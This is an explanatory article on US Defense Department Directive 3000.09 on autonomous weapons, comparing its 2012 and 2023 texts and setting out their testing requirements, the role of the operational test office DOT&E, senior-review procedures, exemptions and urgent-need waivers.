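# Testing requirements for autonomous weapons under US Defense Department Directive 3000.09

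## The directive, its terms and the office that oversees operational testing

Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US Defense Department's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. It also covers the larger group of weapons that steer themselves to a target a person has chosen. The department issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War, and its newer documents use that name. Many of the directive's requirements concern engineering and testing. Before troops receive a weapon, the department is supposed to have good grounds for believing that the weapon will attack what its users intend and nothing else.

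### What kind of rule it is

A directive is an internal order that establishes policy, assigns responsibilities and delegates authority within the department, according to the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the rulebook for the department's own publications. With a narrow exception, only the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary can approve one. Instructions to the public or to other agencies must go into the Code of Federal Regulations instead. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), still the current text when the rulebook was reissued in 2026, therefore binds the Secretary's office, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. It affects drone manufacturers only indirectly, because their customer has to follow it.

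The department's leaders can amend, cancel or replace a directive after internal coordination and a legal review, without a vote in Congress. The standard timetable for a reissue is 160 working days, though the department can go faster. It would have to do so to meet the 90 days that a presidential memorandum allowed for updating 3000.09, as reported in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). Department of War rules now limit a directive of this kind to twelve pages and keep procedures out of it, while the 2023 text is about twice that length. A successor that follows the limit would have to drop much of the present wording or move it into a lower-ranking document.

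Both versions also allow the Deputy Secretary to waive the senior review, in which three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Senior officials may request this waiver in cases of urgent military need. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) excluded the legal review of a weapon from the waiver. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, although the 2023 text requires legal reviews elsewhere. The waiver does not cover the separate section on testing in either version.

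The department cannot waive a statute on its own authority, but Congress has so far used statutes on autonomous weapons mainly to require information from the department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days. The 2025 act requires an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires notice of any waiver. None of these provisions prevents the department from changing the directive or granting a waiver.

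### Two texts and their purpose

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the 2012 text on 21 November. A revision in May 2017 updated titles and references but did not change the policy. Kathleen Hicks, a later Deputy Secretary, approved the 2023 text, which took effect on 25 January. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributes the update to a decade of changes in the department and in the world, and to the department's requirement to reissue directives periodically.

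The purpose of both is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, and it includes unacceptable collateral damage. Under the directive's broad definition of failure, a weapon can fail even when every component works as built. Failures include software errors and malfunctions, but also human error, jamming, decoys, enemy hacking and unforeseen battlefield situations.

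In 2023 the department added an explanation of what it means to minimize failure. Programs must reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but not necessarily to the lowest possible level. The 2023 text sets no numerical threshold for "acceptable".

### Who picks the target

The directive's categories depend on the part a person plays in choosing targets, and hardly at all on how advanced the software is.

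An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Just Security describes the Israeli Harpy drone as arguably meeting this definition. Since the early 1990s, the Harpy has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects and engages targets by itself, but its operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a shipborne defensive gun, is an example when a crew monitors it. It has been in the fleet since the 1980s and can fire at incoming threats faster than any human, according to former Pentagon officials Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. The directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous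 because they choose their own targets, even though the operator can veto a target.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. With a "fire and forget" missile, for example, a pilot selects an enemy aircraft and launches the missile, which then steers itself. A semi-autonomous system may also find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot, provided the operator still decides what to attack.

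The hard cases lie between that last category and full autonomy. The 2023 text gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of a specific target group, and excludes a general class of targets, such as every tank of a certain model. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a drone swarm is launched at a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time it arrives. The definition does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one and still count as attacking a group that an operator selected.

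The same weapon can also fall into different categories depending on how its owner uses it. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", able to intervene while the drone carries out the mission. But its chief executive reportedly described a practice in which the operator makes the final decision on each target, which would make that use semi-autonomous. The classification affects how much approval a weapon needs, but the testing rules cover both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

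In 2023 the department shortened "human operator" to "operator" and renamed "human-supervised" weapons "operator-supervised", though the glossary still defines an operator as a person. It also dropped a 2012 requirement that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be designed not to start choosing their own targets if the radio link failed. But the 2023 text exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously.

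### What falls outside, and what the directive does not forbid

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator guides manually, for instance by laser or wire. In 2023 the department added an explicit exclusion for systems that are not weapon systems. An unarmed surveillance drone is therefore exempt, however independently it flies. Horowitz and Kahn argue in a Council on Foreign Relations article that software that recommends targets to commanders is not a weapon system, because people decide whether to pass the targets on. If that view is accepted, the directive's testing rules would not cover such software, even though a fault in it could contribute to an attack on the wrong building.

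US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service notes, contrary to a number of news reports. The directive also does not require a "human in the loop", despite a common belief that it does, and the phrase "in the loop" appears in neither version. Even an autonomous weapon that would select people as targets is allowed if it passes senior review. Just Security suggests that a natural reading of the directive shows the military not currently authorizing any offensive fully autonomous weapon. The wording does not support that conclusion, because the directive sets out how a weapon can be approved but contains no information on whether any has been.

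The directive requires a weapon's design to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a single weapon. Judgment means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control. On this reading, a commander who sends a radar-hunting drone into an area known to hold only enemy radars may have exercised enough judgment, even though nobody approves the individual strike.

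Testing matters more for an autonomous weapon than for a rifle, because the less a person can intervene after launch, the more the decision to launch depends on knowing in advance how the weapon will behave.

### One drone, four kinds of checking

The directive calls for verification and validation, and for developmental and operational testing, but its glossary defines none of these terms. A hypothetical example can illustrate their usual engineering meanings. Suppose the Army orders a small drone that searches a marked area for mobile missile launchers and attacks any it finds. The specification requires the drone to recognize a launcher from one kilometer away in nine cases out of ten, and to break off within one second if it strays outside the area.

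In verification, engineers check the drone against that specification. They inspect the code, feed recorded images to the recognition software and simulate a thousand boundary crossings to time the response. The drone passes if it recognizes 92 of 100 launchers and always breaks off in time.

Validation checks whether the drone does what its users need, and the drone may still fail this check. The specification may describe launchers parked in the open in daylight, while the brigade that wants the drone expects to find them under camouflage nets in the rain. The builders could then meet every requirement in the contract with a drone that does not do what the brigade needs.

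Developmental testing takes place while the design can still change. The program's engineers fly prototypes over a range to look for faults. They might find that engine vibration blurs the camera's images at high speed, fit a new mount and fly again. The operators may have years of experience with the prototype, and the targets may be in positions specified in the test plan.

Operational testing is done without that help. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users", together with the evaluation of the results. Soldiers with ordinary training now launch the drone, while an opposing force jams its signals, puts out decoys and drives civilian-looking trucks through the search area. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, adequate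 testing identifies the conditions in which a weapon performs well and those in which it has deficiencies, so that developers can fix the deficiencies before troops use it in a conflict.

The four overlap in practice. Test flights are one way to gather the evidence about the drone that verification and validation require, so a single flight may serve both.

### The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation

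The people who run a weapons program have reasons to be lenient when judging whether its operational testing was realistic enough, because a bad result can delay or end the program. Congress responded to this problem in September 1983 by creating the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which also refers to the Director's office). *Fact Sheet*, from POGO, a watchdog group that campaigns for the office, traces the decision to reports of M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam and to embarrassing test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. According to POGO's *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire, Again*, the aim was to protect operational testing from the influence of the procurement bureaucracy.

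Section 139 of title 10 of the U.S. Code is the legal basis for the office that oversees operational testing. The President appoints its Director from civilian life, without regard to party and with the consent of the Senate. The President may remove the Director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. The Director and staff are independent of the two under secretaries responsible for acquisition and for research, and of all other acquisition officials in the department, but the Director must consult closely with them. The Director may see any department records or data the work requires, including data on simulations that the services propose to use in place of or alongside live tests, and may send observers to any operational test.

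The Director may give views directly to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. Congress added this right in 1994. It is narrower than the 1983 arrangement, under which the Director reported directly to the Secretary. Congress deleted the sentence providing for that arrangement in 1993, but descriptions of the post often still include it.

The law also requires the Director to send Congress an annual report by 31 January, at the same time as it goes to the Secretary, the two under secretaries and the heads of the military departments. The report must cover any waivers of, or departures from, planned testing during the year. If it is classified, Congress must also receive an unclassified version. The military departments can comment in an appendix, but the Director can publish the report without their comments if they are late. The annual reporting requirement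 once had an expiry date, which Congress removed in December 2021. A separate provision of the U.S. Code, section 4171, requires the Director to report on individual major programs to the Secretary and the congressional defense committees. If the department decides to use or buy a weapon before such a report is ready, the Director must submit it as soon as practicable afterwards.

The office's independence has limits that matter for autonomous weapons. Section 139 limits the Director's responsibility for developmental testing to giving advice, so in the invented case the office would have no authority over the flights that exposed the blurred camera. The section also entitles the Director to "sufficient" professional staff but doesn't set a number. The Director monitors operational testing across the department, but DOT&E reserves its closest supervision for programs on its oversight list.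 A cheap drone program may be too small to count automatically as a major program, in which case it gets that supervision only if the Director adds it to the list.

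## What must be tested, before fielding and after each change

Section 3 of the 2023 directive applies the testing rules to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not DOT&E supervises the program and whichever acquisition pathway (set of buying procedures) it follows. A drone program too small for the oversight list, for example, still has to follow them. The 2012 text had no clause to stop programs from using a fast pathway to justify less testing.

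### What the tests have to show

Paragraph 1.2.a of the 2023 text requires testing, together with training, doctrine and tactics, to provide "sufficient confidence" in how the weapon will behave.

The weapon must work as anticipated in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive enemy changes tactics after seeing the weapon at work. If the missile crews in the earlier example notice that the Army's drone ignores covered vehicles, they will throw tarpaulins over their launchers and perhaps mount plywood tubes on farm trucks as decoys. A test team that uses the same decoys on every flight would never learn how the drone performs against such changes in tactics.

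The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Testers could give the drone a thirty-minute window, let a launcher drive out of the search area in the twenty-ninth minute, and jam the radio link at the same moment. Because the drone could not reach its operator, it would pass only if it broke off the engagement.

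Paragraph 1.2.a also requires enough robustness to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. Failures here include human error and enemy action, so flying the drone until a part breaks would test for only a small share of them.

Section 3 adds specific kinds of testing, including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines emergent behavior as coherent patterns in a whole system that are difficult or impossible to predict from its parts. For example, two drones searching a narrow valley might each follow a sound rule for avoiding collisions yet keep pushing each other out of the search area. Testers cannot write a test for a behavior they have not imagined, so they have to vary the conditions widely and look through the results for surprises. According to the guidebook,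 testing the components together is necessary but may not reveal every such behavior.

Programs must also test cybersecurity repeatedly. Each software release can introduce new vulnerabilities. If the weapon contains AI, testing must show that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". Those requirements determine how demanding the test is, so a drone could pass even if its requirements cover only launchers parked in the open.

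For weapons with AI, testing must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new input data, such as images of a launcher the enemy has just introduced. For weapons that need senior review, tests before fielding must have shown that reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behavior in time. The Department of Defense gives no figure for "rapidly" in the 2023 text. Reprogramming also changes the weapon, so it must be tested again. If engineers need two days to update the software and testers need two months to check it, the troops must wait two months or use untested software.

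### A sixth state for a loitering munition

The rules for changes after initial operational testing use two terms from the directive's glossary. An operating state reflects the status of the system, and a state transition matrix shows how the system can move between states.

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. A hypothetical one has five operating states: transit, search, track, attack and abort. Each state could in principle lead to any of the five, including itself, so the matrix of possible transitions has 5 × 5 = 25 entries. When the munition loses sight of a vehicle, it returns to searching and must identify its target again.

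After initial operational testing, engineers add a sixth state, "reacquire". The munition now predicts where a vehicle hidden behind a building will come out, and resumes tracking whatever appears there. The matrix grows by 11 entries to 36. The new entries, in the last row and last column below, are five transitions into the new state, five out of it, and one for staying in it.

| From / to | Transit | Search | Track | Attack | Abort | Reacquire |
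|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Search | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Track | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Attack | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Abort | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Reacquire | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

A "yes" means the munition can go directly from the state on the left to the state at the top. The "no" entries also matter for safety. For example, the munition cannot go directly from search to attack, so it must track a vehicle before it dives.

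Under the 2023 text, the program must check that the update has not degraded critical safety features. Engineers would rerun old tests, such as whether the munition still aborts at the edge of its area, using simulation and other automated tools wherever feasible. The software tests must also identify the new state and any other relevant changes. The new state then gets its own tests, as DOT&E directs. In these tests, vehicles might disappear behind a building and come out late or on another street, or a civilian truck might come out instead.

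The changed matrix may also require follow-on operational testing of the whole munition. This is a matter of judgment, but there is good reason to test in this case, because the munition can now go from track to reacquire, back to track and on to attack, and could hit a vehicle other than the one it identified. Tests of the reacquire state alone could miss this error, because the munition would select the wrong vehicle in that state but attack it two steps later.

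Some important changes do not alter the matrix. If engineers retrain the image-recognition software, all 36 entries stay the same, but the munition may start tracking different vehicles. The program would still have to test the change, because the 2023 text requires "appropriate" verification, validation and testing of any further change to the system. The directive also doesn't specify how finely a program must divide its states. If a program treats tracking and reacquiring as a single state called "pursue", a change within that state does not change the matrix, so the clause on whole-system testing does not apply.

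The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends "code isolation", in which developers keep safety-critical software separate from the rest to reduce retesting. A change to the format of a status report, for example, then needs only limited tests. Isolation helps least when recognition software changes, because the choice of target depends on that software.

### How the wording changed

In 2012 the Department of Defense put the directive's testing rules in Enclosure 2, which was shorter and in some places stricter than the current Section 3. The table compares the main clauses, including those in the policy paragraphs.

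| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Result of testing, training and doctrine | They "will ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | They "will provide sufficient confidence" that weapons do |
| Adversaries | Adaptive | Adaptive, and taking "realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area, and other environmental and operational limits |
| Emergent behavior | Arising from complex operational environments | Arising from any cause |
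| Software tests after a change | A mandatory regression test | Tests using "best-available DoD means and methods" |
| What those tests must identify | New operating states and changes in the matrix | New operating states and "other relevant changes" |
| New or revised operating state | Mandatory "integrated" testing | "Appropriate and tailored additional" testing, as directed by DOT&E |
| Whole-system retest after a matrix change | Possible, as directed by DOT&E | Possible, as directed by DOT&E |
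| Repeated cyber tests, AI robustness, reprogramming, monitoring | No clause in the testing section | Required |

No finite series of tests can ensure that a weapon will function as anticipated, so "sufficient confidence" more accurately describes what testing can provide, though someone must still decide how much confidence is sufficient. However, the opening of Section 3 in the 2023 text still gives its purpose as "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

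There is a plausible technical reason for replacing the regression test. A regression test reruns old tests on new software to check that what used to work still works. This suits conventional code, where the same input should give the same output before and after an unrelated change. A retrained neural network will answer differently on some images even if it has improved overall, so a changed answer does not by itself indicate a fault. But "best-available" depends on what the department has, so a program can comply using poor tools if the department has nothing better for testing neural networks.

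The 2012 directive automatically required testing for new operating states. The 2023 directive requires this testing only as DOT&E directs and lets the office tailor it. But the 2023 directive also requires the military department or agency that owns the weapon to provide for monitoring to identify when a change in the design or the operational environment calls for more testing. Under Enclosure 2 of the 2012 directive, only changes to the system itself led to new tests.

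### The price of confidence

The directive does not specify a confidence level, maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials for "sufficient confidence." The 2023 text requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The Department of Defense lists this among research and development priorities, next to new test methods. This leaves the department to work out the thresholds, which are not in the directive.

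A simple calculation, which appears in neither text, illustrates what a threshold would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the munition fails in any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, testers need so many clean trials that a munition failing exactly 1 time in 100 would get through them all less than 5% of the time:

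0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 100 takes 299 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total rises to 473. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Thirty trials without a failure show only that the rate is below about 9.5%.

A good weapon can also fail such a test. A munition with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. To be fairly sure of passing, a program therefore needs either a munition much better than the threshold or a test plan with enough trials to allow one or two failures.

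The assumption of independence is also hard to meet. If all 299 flights took place over one field on one sunny afternoon, they would not reveal a problem with low cloud, and the count would overstate the evidence. The result also applies only to the version of the weapon that flew and the mix of conditions it met. Retraining can change many of a neural network's internal settings at once. The old trials may still be a reason for optimism about the retrained network, but the 95% figure no longer applies because they tested a different network. Moving the munition from desert to snowy forest weakens the evidence in much the same way, even if the software is unchanged.

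According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, weather, terrain, background traffic, enemy actions and the behavior of friendly forces could easily combine into billions or trillions of different situations. If testers spread 299 trials evenly over ten environments, each gets about thirty, which gives only the weak result described above. Machine learning makes it harder to infer how a system will behave in untested situations, because engineers often cannot tell which features of an image the software has learned to use. In one of the guidebook's examples, a vehicle seems to recognize stop signs but is responding to a certain shade of red, which a test with ordinary stop signs would not reveal.

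Some future systems may keep learning after fielding. The guidebook describes test results for these systems as only a "snapshot" of performance. Such a system could drift from the performance its users need, or lose abilities it rarely uses, including some that are very important in an emergency.

### Getting more out of fewer trials

The guidebook, from the department's office for developmental testing, reprints Section 3 and offers methods for meeting it. It is advisory and explicitly does not guarantee that its methods will succeed.

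It mainly recommends not using expensive live trials to answer questions that cheaper tests can answer. Testers start with single components, such as the camera and its recognition software, and run very large numbers of simulated cases to find roughly where performance begins to deteriorate. They then concentrate live tests near that point, since a trial that the weapon is sure to pass or fail teaches them little. If the live results disagree with the simulation, testers find and fix the flaw in the simulation, then run the large batch again. They repeat the cycle with more components and harder conditions until they are testing the whole system. The Department of Defense presents simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. If the 2,995 successes calculated above are simulated, they are evidence about the real munition only to the extent that the simulation resembles the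 real world.

Runtime assurance can also reduce the burden of proof. A simple, predictable onboard monitor watches the autonomous software and can override it, for instance by steering the munition away from the edge of its area. Under the guidebook, weaker evidence about the autonomous software is acceptable if the monitor has been validated. However, the monitor itself needs verification and validation, and the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior is difficult to define. A monitor can check the munition's position fairly easily, but checking whether the vehicle below is really a launcher is harder because the monitor would also need to recognize launchers.

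Testers can also limit the claim they are trying to prove. In task-based certification, the department would approve a system for particular tasks first and add others as evidence accumulates. It might first approve the loitering munition for open desert, and allow its use near towns only after further trials. The guidebook recommends bringing the evidence together in an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a broad claim ("the munition will not attack outside its area") into smaller claims. The assurance case supports each smaller claim with evidence from tests, analysis or mathematical proof, and lists the known objections to it.

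Testers may also plot failures over time and use the trend to estimate when a system will be good enough. The Department of Defense acknowledges that most models for doing this do not account for changes in the environment. This is a serious limitation for a weapon that has to face an adaptive enemy.

A case in the guidebook suggests that careful analysis before testing is worthwhile. A team examined plans for a neural network to fly an uncrewed aircraft, after the program had completed its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. The team mapped who or what controlled each part of the aircraft and looked for commands that could be dangerous if they came too early, too late or not at all. It found 50 safety-critical issues that the mandatory processes had missed, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. One case cannot show how often this would happen.

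### From guidance to a test plan

A program office still has to turn all this into a plan, and official guidance may not make that easy. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the department's software acquisition pathway, which is meant for rapid, repeated releases. They followed an invented AI program through the pathway's planning phase, along with a conventional flight-planning program for comparison. The AI program combined imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person, who made the decision. They judged whether official guidance gave the program office explicit, partial or no direction on five concerns.

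Testing was the only concern on which the AI program received explicit direction, and even that rating depended on supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The core instructions require a test strategy but are less specific about how to set acceptance criteria for software whose behavior varies, or how to establish the range of conditions in which it works. Lugo and Davis warn that an office unaware of the supplement may fall back on methods designed for conventional, predictable software, which were generally sufficient for the flight planner.

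The guidance is weaker on what happens after fielding. It supports monitoring and control of updates, but it has no standard way to detect drift, the loss of performance that occurs as conditions move away from the training data. It does not specify how large a decline should lead to retraining or renewed approval. A program could therefore treat a major model change as an ordinary software update. Lugo and Davis also found no clear requirement to record which data, model and software went into each release. Without such a record, testers may struggle to tell what has changed and which earlier test results still apply.

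These findings come from reading policy, and a single analyst made all the ratings. The scenario did not include weapons that choose their own targets, and Directive 3000.09 is not among the documents that Lugo and Davis list. For an autonomous weapon on the same pathway, the directive would fill part of the gap, since Section 3 requires monitoring for changes that call for more testing. It does not specify how much change requires a retest, so the program would still have to set its own threshold.

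## What the test office decides and who approves the weapon

The military services test their own weapons. Each program works with an operational test agency, which plans and runs the operational tests and independently evaluates the results. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, oversees the standards for this work, and for some programs it also approves the test plans and does its own evaluation. It does not approve any weapon for use, and other officials make that decision for autonomous weapons that need senior review.

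### From two duties to five

In paragraph 2.5 of the 2023 text, the Department of Defense gives DOT&E five duties:

- It oversees the development of standards for realistic operational testing, including what data testers collect and how they test changes after initial operational testing.
- It evaluates whether weapons under its oversight have met the standards for rigorous testing in realistic conditions.
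- It sets standards for collecting data and monitoring weapons after fielding.
- It coordinates with the under secretary for research and engineering and the service that owns the weapon, so that monitoring picks up changes that call for more testing.
- It approves operational and live-fire test plans for major programs and for others it has designated. Live-fire tests examine how well a system survives attack and how lethal its own munitions are.

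The 2012 text had only the first two duties, in slightly different words. The 2023 text added plan approval, though the department's general testing rules already gave DOT&E that power. The larger change is that DOT&E now helps monitor weapons that troops already have.

Other offices share the work. The research under secretary oversees and evaluates developmental testing, including its standards and metrics. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on testing AI and advises the Secretary on the AI and cybersecurity of these weapons. The services design the weapons, perform the tests and certify that operators are properly trained. For example, the owning service would fly the trials that DOT&E directs for the loitering munition's "reacquire" state.

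The duty to evaluate applies only to weapons "under DOT&E oversight". For other weapons, the directive requires testing, but it doesn't require anyone outside the service that wants the weapon to evaluate the operational tests.

### Getting onto the oversight list

Major defense acquisition programs are on the oversight list by law. DOT&E can add others under the criteria in *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98, 2024). A program qualifies if its cost may reach the threshold for a major program, if Congress or the department is highly interested in it, or if it provides a critical warfighting capability or a militarily significant change to an existing system. Autonomy is not a criterion, though a cheap drone that chooses its own targets could qualify as a critical capability.

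The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation* (2020), or Instruction 5000.89, allowed DOT&E to add any program to its oversight list at any time. A program could be removed once testing and reporting were complete and development had stabilized with no significant upgrades under way. A weapon whose developers keep retraining its software might never meet the requirement for stable development. The U.S. Air Force's *Administrative Changes to DODI 5000.89_DAFI 99-103, Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation* (2025) confirms that the 2024 instruction replaced the operational and live-fire parts of the 2020 one. The 2024 instruction's paragraph on the oversight list contains no removal criteria.

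A program on the list must submit its test plan to DOT&E at least 30 days before the test, unless the parties agree otherwise. Operational testing cannot start until DOT&E has approved the plan and the resources for it. If testers cannot carry out the whole plan, DOT&E must agree to the changes. If they lose required data, the test is incomplete unless DOT&E waives the requirement. DOT&E then analyzes the data itself and reports to the Secretary's office, the services and Congress. A major program may not go beyond low-rate production until DOT&E has submitted its report on initial operational testing, but the report does not have to be favorable.

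A program that is not on the list faces none of these checks. Under the 2020 instruction, the program's own service approved its test strategy, and the instruction's principles were only a "best practice" for such programs. The 2024 instruction is stricter because it commits the department to operational testing of all systems bought through its acquisition system. It still requires DOT&E's approval only for listed programs.

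### What the manual on AI adds

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 gives little detail on how to test a neural network. DOT&E provided more in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and cites the directive as part of its authority. Test plans must comply with the directive where it applies.

The manual's most useful rule may be that testers must hold back an independent dataset that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never see. Without this rule, a contractor could tune recognition software to the images the government uses to judge it. The dataset must include both familiar and unfamiliar cases. Testers must also have access to the training data and the technical details of the models, and plans must specify when and how often developers train the models.

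After fielding, the program manager must have a plan that includes criteria for further testing. This partly fills the gap that Lugo and Davis found in the guidance for software programs. The manual doesn't specify how large a decline in performance should lead to new tests, but it requires the program to state a figure or at least describe what decline would count. Operational testers must also support timely detection of data drift and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

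DOT&E approves exceptions to the manual for systems on the oversight list. The manual excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error from rewards), and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. A weapon that uses these methods must still meet the directive's testing rules, but its testers have less official guidance.

### Two reviews before a weapon reaches the troops

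If the Army's launcher-hunting drone needs senior review, it goes through two reviews. The first comes before formal development, at the Milestone B decision point for a major program and after the preliminary design review for a smaller one. The second comes before fielding, which the 2023 text defines as making a weapon available for operational use. A weapon sent to a combat unit for real missions therefore counts as fielded, even if the program calls it a prototype.

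| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Controls, training and doctrine have been shown to allow for it |
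| Failures | The design addresses and minimizes them | Safety and cybersecurity measures are in place, with monitoring for changes |
| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability, effectiveness and suitability in realistic conditions | Tests assess performance in those conditions and have shown that reprogramming is fast enough |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

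The first review also covers the limits on an engagement and the risks to people and objects that are not targets. Both reviews check that any AI is consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI.

At the first review, the three officials would examine the Army's plans for testing the drone. The plans must be adequate for the "potential consequences of an unintended engagement", so a drone carrying a large warhead near towns should face more demanding tests than one carrying a small warhead over open desert. If every trial is planned for sunshine, this review is the best time to object, because changing a plan costs less than repeating the tests.

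At the second review, the officials look at the test results. The clause on testing requires them to verify that the tests assess the drone's performance and reliability, but it sets no minimum result. The officials can still refuse a drone that did badly, and the Army cannot field it without their approval.

In 2012 the Department of Defense gave both decisions to the same three officials: the under secretary for policy, a single under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The two reviews no longer have the same members. The under secretary for research, whose office oversees developmental testing, now helps approve the plans but has no vote in the later review of the results.

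DOT&E has no vote at either review. It has a representative on the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, which supports the approvers and also includes people from the three under secretaries' offices, the General Counsel's office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer's staff and the Joint Staff. The representative can raise objections there, but the 2023 text does not require the approvers to obtain or follow a DOT&E finding. If a drone is not on the oversight list, DOT&E may not have evaluated it.

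A weapon may need both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. If the Army wanted its drone to hunt artillery as well as launchers, it would probably have to start again at the first review. A minor software fix would need only the testing that Section 3 requires.

### Four kinds of weapon that skip the review

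The 2023 text exempts four categories from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend installations with personnel, or platforms with people on board, against sudden or overwhelming attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming.

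The two defensive categories and the jamming category cover only materiel targets (equipment, not people). A ship's gun that shoots down missiles under a crew's supervision is exempt, but the same gun would need review if it were set to select swimmers as targets. Commanders may not use an exempt weapon this way without specific approval.

The 2012 text had three categories of exempt weapons. In 2023 the department added a fourth, for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. It also extended the exemption for defending installations and crewed platforms to networked weapons, which may be some distance from what they protect. Exempt weapons still need testing and ordinary acquisition approval.

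Under the 2023 text, the acquisition under secretary must ensure that department guidance requires programs to document any decision that a weapon is exempt from review, both before formal development and before fielding. The working group advises a service on whether a weapon needs review only if the service asks. A service can therefore classify its own drone as semi-autonomous and avoid review by the three officials without any outside office's agreement.

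### What an urgent-need waiver removes

The urgent-need waiver covers Section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c, which together make up the senior review. Under the 2023 text, any one of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary for the waiver. The 2012 text joined its three approvers with "and", which suggests that all three had to ask.

A waiver leaves the testing rules in Section 3 in force, but it removes the directive's main deadline for test results. Section 3 requires rigorous testing without specifying that it must be finished before fielding. The second review in effect sets that deadline, because officials need the test results to conduct it. With a waiver, a service might try to field a weapon first and finish testing later. That would be hard to reconcile with the policy that testing must provide sufficient confidence in the weapon, but the directive would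 not give anyone the specific task of preventing it.

The 2012 directive excluded legal review from what the Deputy Secretary could waive. The current version drops that exception, so the Deputy Secretary can now waive the check by three senior officials that lawyers have finished the review in coordination with the department's General Counsel. The services must still carry out legal reviews before they buy or modify these weapons, because the waiver does not cover paragraph 2.9.c, which requires them.

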